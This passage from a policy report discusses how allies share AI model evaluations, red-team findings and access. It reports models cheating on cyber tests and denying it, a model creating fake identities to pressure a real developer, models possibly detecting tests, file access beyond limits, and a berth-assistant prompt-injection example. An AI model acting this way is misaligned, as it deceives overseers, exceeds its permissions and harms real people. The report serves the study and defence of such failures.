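The partners need to fix the model's settings as well as its version: the standing instructions it is given, the randomness of its answers, the tools it can use, the time or text it may use on a task, and which safeguards are on. Hosts with copies of the weights can confirm they have the same version by comparing fingerprints of the file, but a partner with remote access has to trust the developer's label. A partner that gets access late may get a different model if the developer has kept training it in the meantime.

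Scoring is harder than it looks because models can cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five did it. Most would not admit it when asked. If country A's scorers count a cheat as a success and country B's count it as a failure, the two countries will report different abilities from the same behaviour.

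Two scorers should mark some of the same transcripts to check how well they agree. Suppose each reads the same 100 transcripts and marks ten as dangerous. If they agree on 90 of the 100, they have marked only five of the same transcripts as dangerous. They would agree on about 82 if each had picked ten at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A partner that receives scores without transcripts can't make this check.

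Each team should then run the test without knowing the other's results, because people tend to stop looking once they have found what they expected. The teams also need similar budgets. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time, a team that can try it 100 times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing it work, while a team limited to ten tries has only a 40 per cent chance.

Finally, the teams exchange their records and rerun the questions on which their results differ, changing one setting at a time until the difference disappears. Unequal access does the most damage at this step, because if B never had the version that A tested, it can't rerun A's tests and has to take A's explanation on trust.

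### Joint tests in 2024 and 2025

Britain and the US published joint tests of two models in late 2024, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year, did the American testing. The two institutes shared their findings but mostly ran separate tests, in a limited period before each model's release. Their hacking tests gave opposite results, which is the main reason those results are useful.

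| Model | Tester | Test | Model's score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | Apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US | 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | Apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 46% |

Sonnet did slightly worse than an existing model in the American tests and o1 did clearly better, but in the British tests Sonnet did better and o1 did worse. Some of this difference is probably chance, since in the American tests Sonnet trailed by one challenge and o1 led by four. The institutes also used different questions, many of which UK AISI had written itself. Someone who read only one institute's results would have been too confident about which model was the better hacker. The two teams agreed about Sonnet's safeguards, which both usually defeated.

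A wider group of governments has since practised joint testing. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with ten members in November 2024, and its name now refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Specialists from the US, Britain and Singapore led its first exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

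In early 2025, Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and people checked an AI judge's scores. A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for hacking.

The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and the third drew on public test questions, so the members had roughly equal access and nobody needed a clearance. That made the exercises a good way to learn how to test together, but an easier task than comparing results on an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

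CAISI's work is at the other extreme in classified settings, where specialists from American defence, energy and intelligence agencies can use secret information to judge a model's answers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had been updated. CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations by then, but it doesn't appear to have published how many were classified. An ally can't use the total to judge how thoroughly CAISI has tested any particular danger, and it can't see the classified results without a disclosure decision.

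### UK AISI's tests of Mythos models

In its recent work with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than models' hacking ability. It also ran simulations to find out whether models helping an AI company with its safety research would sabotage that research. It tested unreleased versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 and compared them with two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

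UK AISI ran the tests that led to its August disclosure from 25 to 28 July 2026 on seven models, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In one run, Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a real programmer to accept malicious code. The programmer didn't accept it, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

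UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it acknowledged that these choices helped make the behaviour possible. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute identified five possible contributing factors. A partner that ran the same questions with the filters on, or without internet access, might have seen nothing unusual.

Repeating the test also mattered, because Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. A team with time for only three runs would have had a 49 per cent chance (0.79³) of missing this behaviour.

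Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses in October, a rare public example of a developer and a government examining the same behaviour. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was better training, and the other, much less reassuring, was that the newer models had detected that they were being tested. The two organisations could investigate this by repeating the same task with progressively fewer signs that it is a test. If the bad behaviour returned as the signs disappeared, training would be the weaker explanation.

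### Autumn 2026: Britain loses early access

American officials began influencing who could use new models well before they restricted British testers. In June the Office of the National Cyber Director and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August, partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity programmes also needed government approval, according to CNBC sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary.

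Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic announced that only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. It didn't publicly explain why British testers were left out.

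The decision worried officials in the British government and at UK AISI, according to people quoted by the Financial Times (cited in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). But a Cabinet Office spokesperson said publicly that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

At that point, Mythos 5.1 could have been an exception. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) understood the request to cover the models launched that week. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25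 September.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports two reasons a senior American official gave Politico for the US reviewing models first. The government wanted to make American systems secure before companies shared the models with partners, and it wanted to go first because the developers were American. The official described going first as existing policy for every new leading model. UK AISI's earlier test of Astra doesn't necessarily contradict this, since American testers may have finished with Astra by then. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

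On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), described the new position more narrowly, saying that developers could now give Britain early access without going against the administration, but did not have to.

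Access seems to have resumed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November that it had been restored after 17 days. That count runs from Politico's report to The Telegraph's. Mythos 5.1 had already been in use for more than three weeks when Politico's report appeared, so British testers waited at least 40 days after the model's release for access.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the next major launch, on 9 November. There appears to be no public account of whether UK AISI tested it beforehand. The American block has ended, but testing may not have returned to its earlier routine.

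### What lost days cost

During the dispute, UK AISI could still have used Fable 5.1, the public model released alongside Mythos 5.1, to study the shared model's general behaviour and its public safeguards. Testers couldn't have used it to measure the model's full hacking ability, because Fable's extra safeguards block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, as Anthropic explained when it launched the previous versions.

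American access also let some testers start finding problems earlier than others. Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but a team preparing to run the model would want to know about it before setting up its own test.

A simple calculation shows how much evidence a team loses when its time is cut. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. The highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

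(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When a model passes every one of n trials, statisticians often use the shortcut 3 ÷ n to estimate the upper limit on its failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is about 1 per cent after 300 trials and about 3 per cent after 100, so a model with a perfect score on 100 trials could still fail about once in every 33 attempts.

Suppose B has planned 20 working days of testing at 15 trials a day. The 17-day block in 2026 covered about 12 working days. If B loses 12 days and the release date doesn't move, B has eight days left for testing.

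| Working days | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 8 | 120 | 2.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 75 | 3.9% | 53% |

Detecting rare behaviour takes far more trials. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 and found some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked. A team would need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 trials.

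The trials also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If B asks 30 questions ten times each, the ten answers to each question will tend to be similar. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the 300 trials provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)), and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1 to about 5 per cent. B would do better to ask more questions and repeat each one less.

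An attacker trying to get past the safeguards keeps the attempts that nearly work and improves them, rather than sampling at random. A low failure rate on a fixed list of questions is therefore a poor guide to how long a determined attacker would need.

Some problems take time to appear, however many trials a team runs at once. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks on a network were hard to test in a short period. If B loses 12 days, it can partly make up for the lost time by renting more computers, but it can't fit a three-week task into eight days.

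### Working around unequal access

B can still contribute to a test of a model it isn't allowed to use, for example by sending its test as a program that A's developer runs on its own machines. The program can contain rules for follow-up questions, such as asking for working code whenever the model names a real flaw. But B has to anticipate which answers will need a follow-up, and a small mistake can waste days. If the program crashes twice and the developer takes three days each time to return the error message, B loses six days. B should try the program on a model it can download before sending it.

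The same method can help A's developer. Once C has retrained its copy on intercepted messages, the developer's engineers may not inspect the new version, but they could send C a test for hidden damage to the model's refusals. C would run the test and return the scores.

Allies could also replace secret tasks with unclassified stand-ins. B could invent a port with cranes, locks and backup power that resemble those of its naval port, and let everyone test the model on that. The invented port may be easier or harder to attack than the real one, and nobody outside B would know. B can check by running both versions of the task on several older models it already holds on its classified network. If models that do well on the real task also do well on the stand-in, the stand-in is probably useful. A new model may still break the pattern, perhaps because it recognises the real port's equipment from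 its training data.

Mixed teams at one site get the deepest access and can settle disagreements in minutes, but they lose independence. Because the testers share a room, tools and often a first impression, they may all follow the same promising idea and overlook another. Each tester should write down a judgement before the group discussion. Mixed teams also depend on the pool of cleared specialists, which may be very small.

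The partners could also divide the subjects. American testers are the natural choice for nuclear questions because of the special rules on Restricted Data, while British testers might take hacking. Each team could then spend longer on its subject, and fewer people would see the most sensitive answers. But no second team would check the results, and in 2024 such a check reversed the ranking of the two models. Some dangers also involve more than one subject, such as a model that hacks into a laboratory to get biological data. If the partners split the work, each should keep perhaps a fifth of its time to repeat part of the other's.

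For B's port test, stand-ins are the best place to start, because all three countries can work on them without waiting for permission. B can then send a smaller set of secret questions as a program, to be run in an enclave if one is available. B would need a mixed team only if the two sets of results disagreed in a way it couldn't explain from outside.

### The case for letting the home country test first

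The United States has serious reasons to review a model before allies test it. A model that finds software flaws quickly is useful to both attackers and defenders, and the US government wants time to repair its own systems before more people can use the model. Each additional test team also adds accounts that attackers could steal. UK AISI's July tests showed that even a capable institute can let an agent reach real people by mistake, though Anthropic's own tests had similar failures.

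The argument is weaker when the ally relies on much the same software. A flaw in a widely used operating system threatens British hospitals as well as American ones, and delaying British testers also delays repairs in Britain. The American review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it does nothing to slow an adversary that uses an open one. It also keeps out the strong team at UK AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

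How much the delay matters depends on what the first team shares. Suppose A and B would each run 300 trials over 20 working days. If they use the same version, settings and scoring, they can pool their results, and 600 trials without a failure would put the highest plausible failure rate at 0.5 per cent. If B joins 12 days late, they have 420 trials and the figure rises only to 0.7 per cent. But if A also keeps its results secret, B has only its own 120 trials and the figure is 2.5 per cent. B must also rely on its own results for questions that only B would ask, such as those about its naval port.

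Some British critics want testing to be compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute that relies on voluntary testing "has no teeth". A British law could require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects Washington to guard its lead more closely, and thinks a British strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than two more years is "unserious". The October reversal suggests he may be too pessimistic, but it was a single decision that followed private lobbying, and Britain can't rely on that happening again.

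A short, fixed head start would address most of the American concern. A's agencies could have five working days alone with each new model, after which B's access would begin automatically unless A gave a written reason against it. B would then have 15 days, enough for 225 trials. If B found no failures, the model's highest plausible failure rate would be 1.3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent after the full period. The official who defended the 2026 request gave no time limit, so British testers could not plan even a shorter test.

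## Reporting results and red-team findings

Suppose A tests a new model first and sends B the results. B can rely on the results only if A's testers explain how they got them. A finding such as "the model cannot take control of a harbour crane" could be based on one attempt or 300, with the safeguards on or off, and B would plan differently in each case.

### What another country needs to know

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public checklists for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists 28 criteria and draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria measure how well testers have explained their work, so a full and honest account of a bad test could still score well. Most of the criteria also suit tests on other subjects,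 and allies could adapt them as follows.

| Item | What the testers should report | Likely mistake if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, with a fingerprint of the weights if they have them | B applies the result to a newer model |
| Safeguards | Which filters and refusals were active | B mistakes a refusal for a lack of ability |
| Tools | Internet access, special software, ability to run code | B gives the model more tools in service than it had in the test |
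| Effort | Attempts, time, text limits, testers' skills and special access | B can't tell an easy attack from one that took months |
| Scoring | Rules, who or what gave the marks, how well scorers agreed | B counts cheating differently from A |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and the plausible range | B treats a chance difference as real |
| Omissions | Tests not run, results withheld and the reason | B assumes that no news is good news |

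Readers of red-team results can easily misjudge how much effort a real attack would take. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that British testers could read the reasoning of the company's internal safety monitors, and that the company switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. An outside attacker would have neither advantage, so a report that gave only the number of successful attacks would make the safeguards look weaker than they were.

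McCaslin and colleagues also want testers to explain which scores would settle whether a model has a dangerous skill. In their example, a score below 60 per cent on a fairly easy test is strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, while a higher score is only a reason to test further. Without this explanation, an ally might take a score of 65 per cent as proof of danger.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint British-American report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, meets much of this standard. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained the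 ability to run arbitrary code. The strongest models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

The institutes disclose that they turned off system-level safeguards on the American models, and warn that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These details help an ally interpret the results. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 per cent, so it might be much better or worse at the attack than that result suggests. But the institutes refer readers to earlier reports for the method behind their combined capability score. McCaslin and colleagues would give no credit for that, because they count only what is in the document itself.

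A narrow confidence interval can mislead. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting results can confuse different definitions of performance. For example, testers might measure a model's success on 41 browser flaws very precisely by repeating each task, and still know little about how well it would do on flaws in port software.

Allies have little existing guidance for reporting red-team findings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers neither red-team testing nor the interpretation of results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting of outside assessments as sparse and inconsistent, with the details depending on what each tester and company agree. Allies would probably have to write their own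 format.

### One finding, written three times

Suppose B wants an AI assistant to assign berths to ships. The assistant must never move a ship without the harbour master's approval. In a simulation, testers from A and B find that it will accept a false approval typed into a weather bulletin.

Only cleared staff in A and B may read the full record. Its summary might be:

> We tested berth assistant version 4.2 (weights fingerprint 7c1e) with filters on, no internet access and one tool, the berth schedule. The schedule copies the one at B's naval port. We typed a false approval into line nine of a weather bulletin because an intercepted message described this method. The assistant moved the ship in 18 of 60 attempts (30%, plausible range 19–43%). With filters off, it did so in 41 of 60. Two scorers agreed on all 120 transcripts, which we attach. The work took two testers three days. We did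 not test bulletins in other languages.

C's testers would receive a version without the intelligence or the details of the naval port:

> We tested berth assistant version 4.2 (weights fingerprint 7c1e) with no internet access and one tool, the berth schedule. The assistant can mistake text inside a forwarded document for an approval. It moved the ship in 18 of 60 attempts with filters on (30%, plausible range 19–43%) and in 41 of 60 with filters off. Two scorers agreed on every transcript. The test took two testers three days. We attach a sample bulletin for an invented port. We have withheld the reason for the test, the original schedule and the transcripts. We did not test bulletins in other languages.

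The developer and the port's operators would get a short notice:

> Version 4.2 of the berth assistant can mistake text in a forwarded document for the harbour master's approval. Government testers have reproduced this repeatedly with the normal filters on. Until the developer supplies a fix, confirm every berth change by telephone.

| Reader | What they can check | What they can no longer check |
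|---|---|---|
| C's testers | Whether the sample bulletin fools their own copy | The scoring, the success rate on the real schedule, whether an adversary already knows the method |
| Developer | Whether it can provoke a similar mistake | Whether its fix stops the original attack |
| Operators | Whether staff are making the telephone calls | Whether the flaw is serious enough to justify them |

All three versions should carry the same reference number. If A's team later finds a mistake in the scoring, it can then correct every version, including the notice on the harbour office wall.

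### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies have long written reports with a tear line, originally a line across the page. The full report went above it, and below it was a version that the reader could tear off and pass to someone with a lower clearance.

The American rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. A tear line must give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources or methods, and its facts and judgements must be consistent with the original. Agencies must issue most threat reports under originator control with a tear line. For some domestic threats, the agency must also rate the source's credibility, using "undetermined" if it has too little information to judge. If it later changes its assessment of a source, it must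 tell everyone who received the tear line.

Readers can ask for a tear line if a report lacks one, or for a more detailed one if it already has one. An agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Requesters may suggest wording, but the originator has to approve it. A refusal needs a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency that wrote the report.

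B couldn't count on these deadlines, though they would suit red-team findings well. The procedure mainly concerns American agencies, and any release to a foreign government must also satisfy the disclosure rules. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the directive probably doesn't bind it at all. An agency may also leave out information from a foreign government that has restricted its use, so A's tear line may omit a finding that B sent on strict terms.

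Sensitive details are also harder to separate from the useful warning in red-team findings than in most intelligence. An agency can warn a port about an attack without revealing which informant reported it. In the berth example, the warning has to include the method of attack. If A's officials removed every trace of how the testers fooled the assistant, they would be left with "the assistant sometimes moves ships without approval", which is too vague for anyone to fix the fault. They should remove the intercepted message and the naval port's schedule, but keep a working example of the attack.

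### The developer without a clearance

The developer is usually the only organisation that can repair the model itself, but its engineers may have no right to see the evidence. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to infer why the government had restricted Fable 5, because the government's letter contained no details.

An earlier project on nuclear weapons went better. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US warheads within the Department of Energy, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024. After a year of tests, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff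 could read, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups.

Anthropic couldn't see the secret test results and wouldn't share its customers' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA examples. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent.

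Those figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were worrying (3.8 ÷ 5.2), whereas in real use such conversations are rare. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a real false-alarm rate of nearly 4 per cent. Anthropic did later see false alarms when people discussed news from the Middle East. It also can't tell which dangers the NNSA left off the list because they were too secret to mention.

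Unclassified findings are much easier to fix. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reports that it fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it. The company also handled more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI that summer, with meetings roughly every week.

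The ChatGPT Agent case is a good argument for sending evidence as well as a severity rating. If CAISI had sent only its first opinion, that the flaws were harmless, OpenAI might not have fixed them.

For the berth assistant, A could give the developer's security staff the sample bulletin for the invented port. Once they have a fix, cleared testers could repeat the secret attack and tell the developer only whether it still works. The original attack succeeded 30 per cent of the time, so if nothing had changed, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be less than 0.1 per cent (0.7²⁰). Twenty failures in a row would show that the fix stops this bulletin, though a false approval hidden in a cargo list might still work.

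### Lessons from software flaws

Software companies and security researchers have handled a similar problem for decades through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the company time to repair it before publishing. The threat of publication gives the company a reason to hurry, and Google's Project Zero team made 90 days a common deadline. Each flaw gets a public identification number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same one.

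Many security teams also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The labels are much simpler than classification markings.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | Possible use for the berth finding |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else | Working bulletin, for named engineers at the developer |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | Technical details, for the developer's repair team |
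| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Short notice, for port operators and their contractors |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | General description, after the fix |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Published account |

The labels rely on trust and have no legal force of their own. Labelling a secret document doesn't make it safe to send to an uncleared engineer, so officials would have to declassify the short notice or write it from unclassified facts before labelling it.

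AI findings also fit the software model imperfectly. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code, but an AI developer may train its model to refuse one wording of a request and find that another still works. The same trick may work on models from several companies, so A might have to warn all of them, including some that never agreed to keep its secrets. A 90-day deadline could also expose C's ships if they were still at sea with the old version when the researcher published.

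### How many flaws are left?

Detailed reports let allies compare their findings and learn more than either could alone. Suppose A's team finds 30 flaws in a model, B's team finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have found 40 different flaws (30 + 25 − 15). They can also use the overlap to estimate how many flaws both teams missed.

B's team found 15 of A's 30 flaws, which is half. If it also found half of all the flaws in the model, then its 25 are half of the total, so the total is about 50:

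30 × 25 ÷ 15 = 50

About 10 flaws therefore remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate of flaws is rough because the numbers are small. The 95 per cent range for the total is about 40 to 60, so between zero and about 20 could remain unseen.

The estimate assumes that both teams tested the same version, that nobody fixed anything in between, that the teams worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. The last assumption is rarely true. If a model has 20 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 10 per cent chance, each team would find about 26 flaws, with about 17 in common. The formula would give a total of 40, when the true figure is 100. Shared tools also make the estimate too low, so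 A and B should usually treat it as a minimum. If they had divided the subjects between them, however, the small overlap would make the estimate too high.

The teams also have to match their lists correctly. If they describe five of the shared flaws so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimated total rises to 75. Short notices can cause the opposite mistake, because two different flaws may look identical without the details.

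If A and B exchange only their totals, they can't make the estimate, because the overlap could be anything from none to 25. With 25 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 30, all of which A had already found, but with five in common it would be 150. A and B could avoid exchanging the full lists by choosing one cleared person from each country to compare them and report only the number of matches.

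### A verdict without the test

An ally often receives only a conclusion. *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint warning that the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published on 22 June 2026, is a public example. In it, six senior officials, two of them American, predicted that the most advanced AI models would transform both cyber attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but named no model, test or source.

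In the statement, the officials called on business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access and prepare for break-ins. They acknowledged that none of this was new. The missing evidence matters little for business leaders, because a company that followed the advice would benefit even if the forecast were wrong.

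A defence ministry outside the Five Eyes would find the warning much less useful. It couldn't tell which models worried the officials, whether the danger came from criminals with ordinary accounts or from states with stolen weights, or whether the agencies had reached their conclusion separately. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) discussed the warning alongside Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos models were unusually good at finding software flaws. If all six officials had relied mainly on that announcement, their signatures would add authority but no new evidence. UK AISI's own tests that spring gave the warning some independent support, but the officials didn't cite them.

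They could probably have revealed more without exposing a source, such as the number of separate tests behind the forecast, their confidence in it, and a result that would change their minds. The British and American institutes published far more about Kimi K3 a month later. Publishing was less risky for the institutes because Moonshot was about to release the weights, and anyone could then repeat the public part of the test.

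An ally that receives only a verdict should treat it as a reason to run its own test. If it can't, it can ask the team that reached the verdict to run a few questions the ally has written. Results that agree with the verdict wouldn't prove all of it, but a clear disagreement would be a good reason to distrust it.

### Secret questions and outside checks

Testers keep questions secret so that models can't memorise the answers, and the international network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. NIST has built a new testing programme around this idea. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a closed environment in which volunteers' models are tested on data their developers have never seen.

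Secrecy also hides mistakes. If one in 20 of A's official answers is wrong, a perfect model would score 95 per cent and nobody outside A would know why. The questions might also be too easy or have little to do with the danger they are meant to measure.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a compromise in which testers publish at least one sample question and answer, with dangerous details blacked out, and explain how typical it is. They would show anything else they withheld to an independent body, such as a national testing institute, which would confirm in the published report that it had seen the material. An ally could then rely on someone other than the team that wrote the test.

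A and B could also use two sets of questions, one public and one secret. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent on 200 public questions and 60 per cent on 200 secret ones. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that wide, so either the model has memorised public answers or the secret questions are harder. The teams can find out which by trying both sets on an older model that finished training before anyone published the public questions. If the older model shows the same gap, the secret questions are probably harder.

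When A retires a set of questions, it could release them to its allies. A would give B a fingerprint of the file before testing starts, and B would later check that the released file matches it, which would show that A hasn't changed the questions since the test. B would never release its naval port questions this way, because they would still describe how to close the port.

For those, B needs a reviewer the other allies trust. UK AISI has the skills, but it depends on American companies and officials for early access to new models. If it reviewed an American test, other allies might reasonably wonder how free it was to criticise what it found. Two reviewers from different countries would be more convincing, though B would have to trust both with a plan for closing its port.

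## Responding to leaks and withdrawn access

Even careful allies may lose control of what they share. A thief might copy the weights, someone might leak a test result or red-team finding, or a partner or developer might end access. Nobody can recall a copied file, but a developer can repair a leaked flaw, and whoever ended access can restore it.

| Event | Whom to tell first | What allies can still reverse | What they can't reverse |
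|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Other hosts, the developer, the governments involved | Keys, accounts and certificates | The thief's copy |
| Leaked finding | Everyone using the model, and the developer | The flaw, by repairing it | What readers have learned |
| Ended access | Units and partners that rely on the model's output | The cut-off, if the other side agrees | Missed tests and operations |

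### Stolen weights

Suppose C's monitoring staff notice that an unusual amount of data has left the machine that holds the weights. They should act in roughly this order:

1. Cut the outgoing connection but leave the machine running, because switching it off would erase memory that may show what the thief did.
2. Revoke every account, key and certificate the thief could have used.
3. Warn the developer and the other hosts, since the thief may be using the same method against them.
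4. Work out which version left and how much of it.
5. Tell the governments involved, including any whose secrets C used in training.

A new encryption key protects only files that C encrypts from then on. The old key still opens any encrypted copy the thief took. C should therefore re-encrypt its own file and make sure everyone destroys the old key.

The gateway's count of outgoing data gives an upper limit on the loss. If 300 gigabytes left through the gateway, the thief has at most 15 per cent of the original 2-terabyte file, but could have 60 per cent of a 500-gigabyte compressed copy.

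If the whole file has been stolen, C has to assume that an adversary is testing attacks on it in private. C should take the model off any task where a hidden failure could kill people, and ask the developer for a replacement. A new version trained from the old one may share many of its weaknesses, so C's testers should check whether attacks that worked on the stolen model also work on the new one.

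### The Mythos Preview claim

It may not be clear from early reports of a leak whether someone stole the weights or used a borrowed login. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview. They had gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration.

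*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group guessed the model's online address using details from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. One member reportedly worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the company had no evidence that the access extended beyond those systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a full account since. There is good evidence that outsiders used the model for about two weeks, but none that they took its weights.

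David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, was guessing when he told Fortune that China must have got in too if an online forum could. His stronger point was that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. If each of 3,000 users had a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 per cent (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), compared with 2 per cent for a team of 20 testers.

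A developer can close a misused account in minutes and read its logs to see what the intruders asked the model, but it can't take back any attack code the model has already written for them.

### Leaked findings

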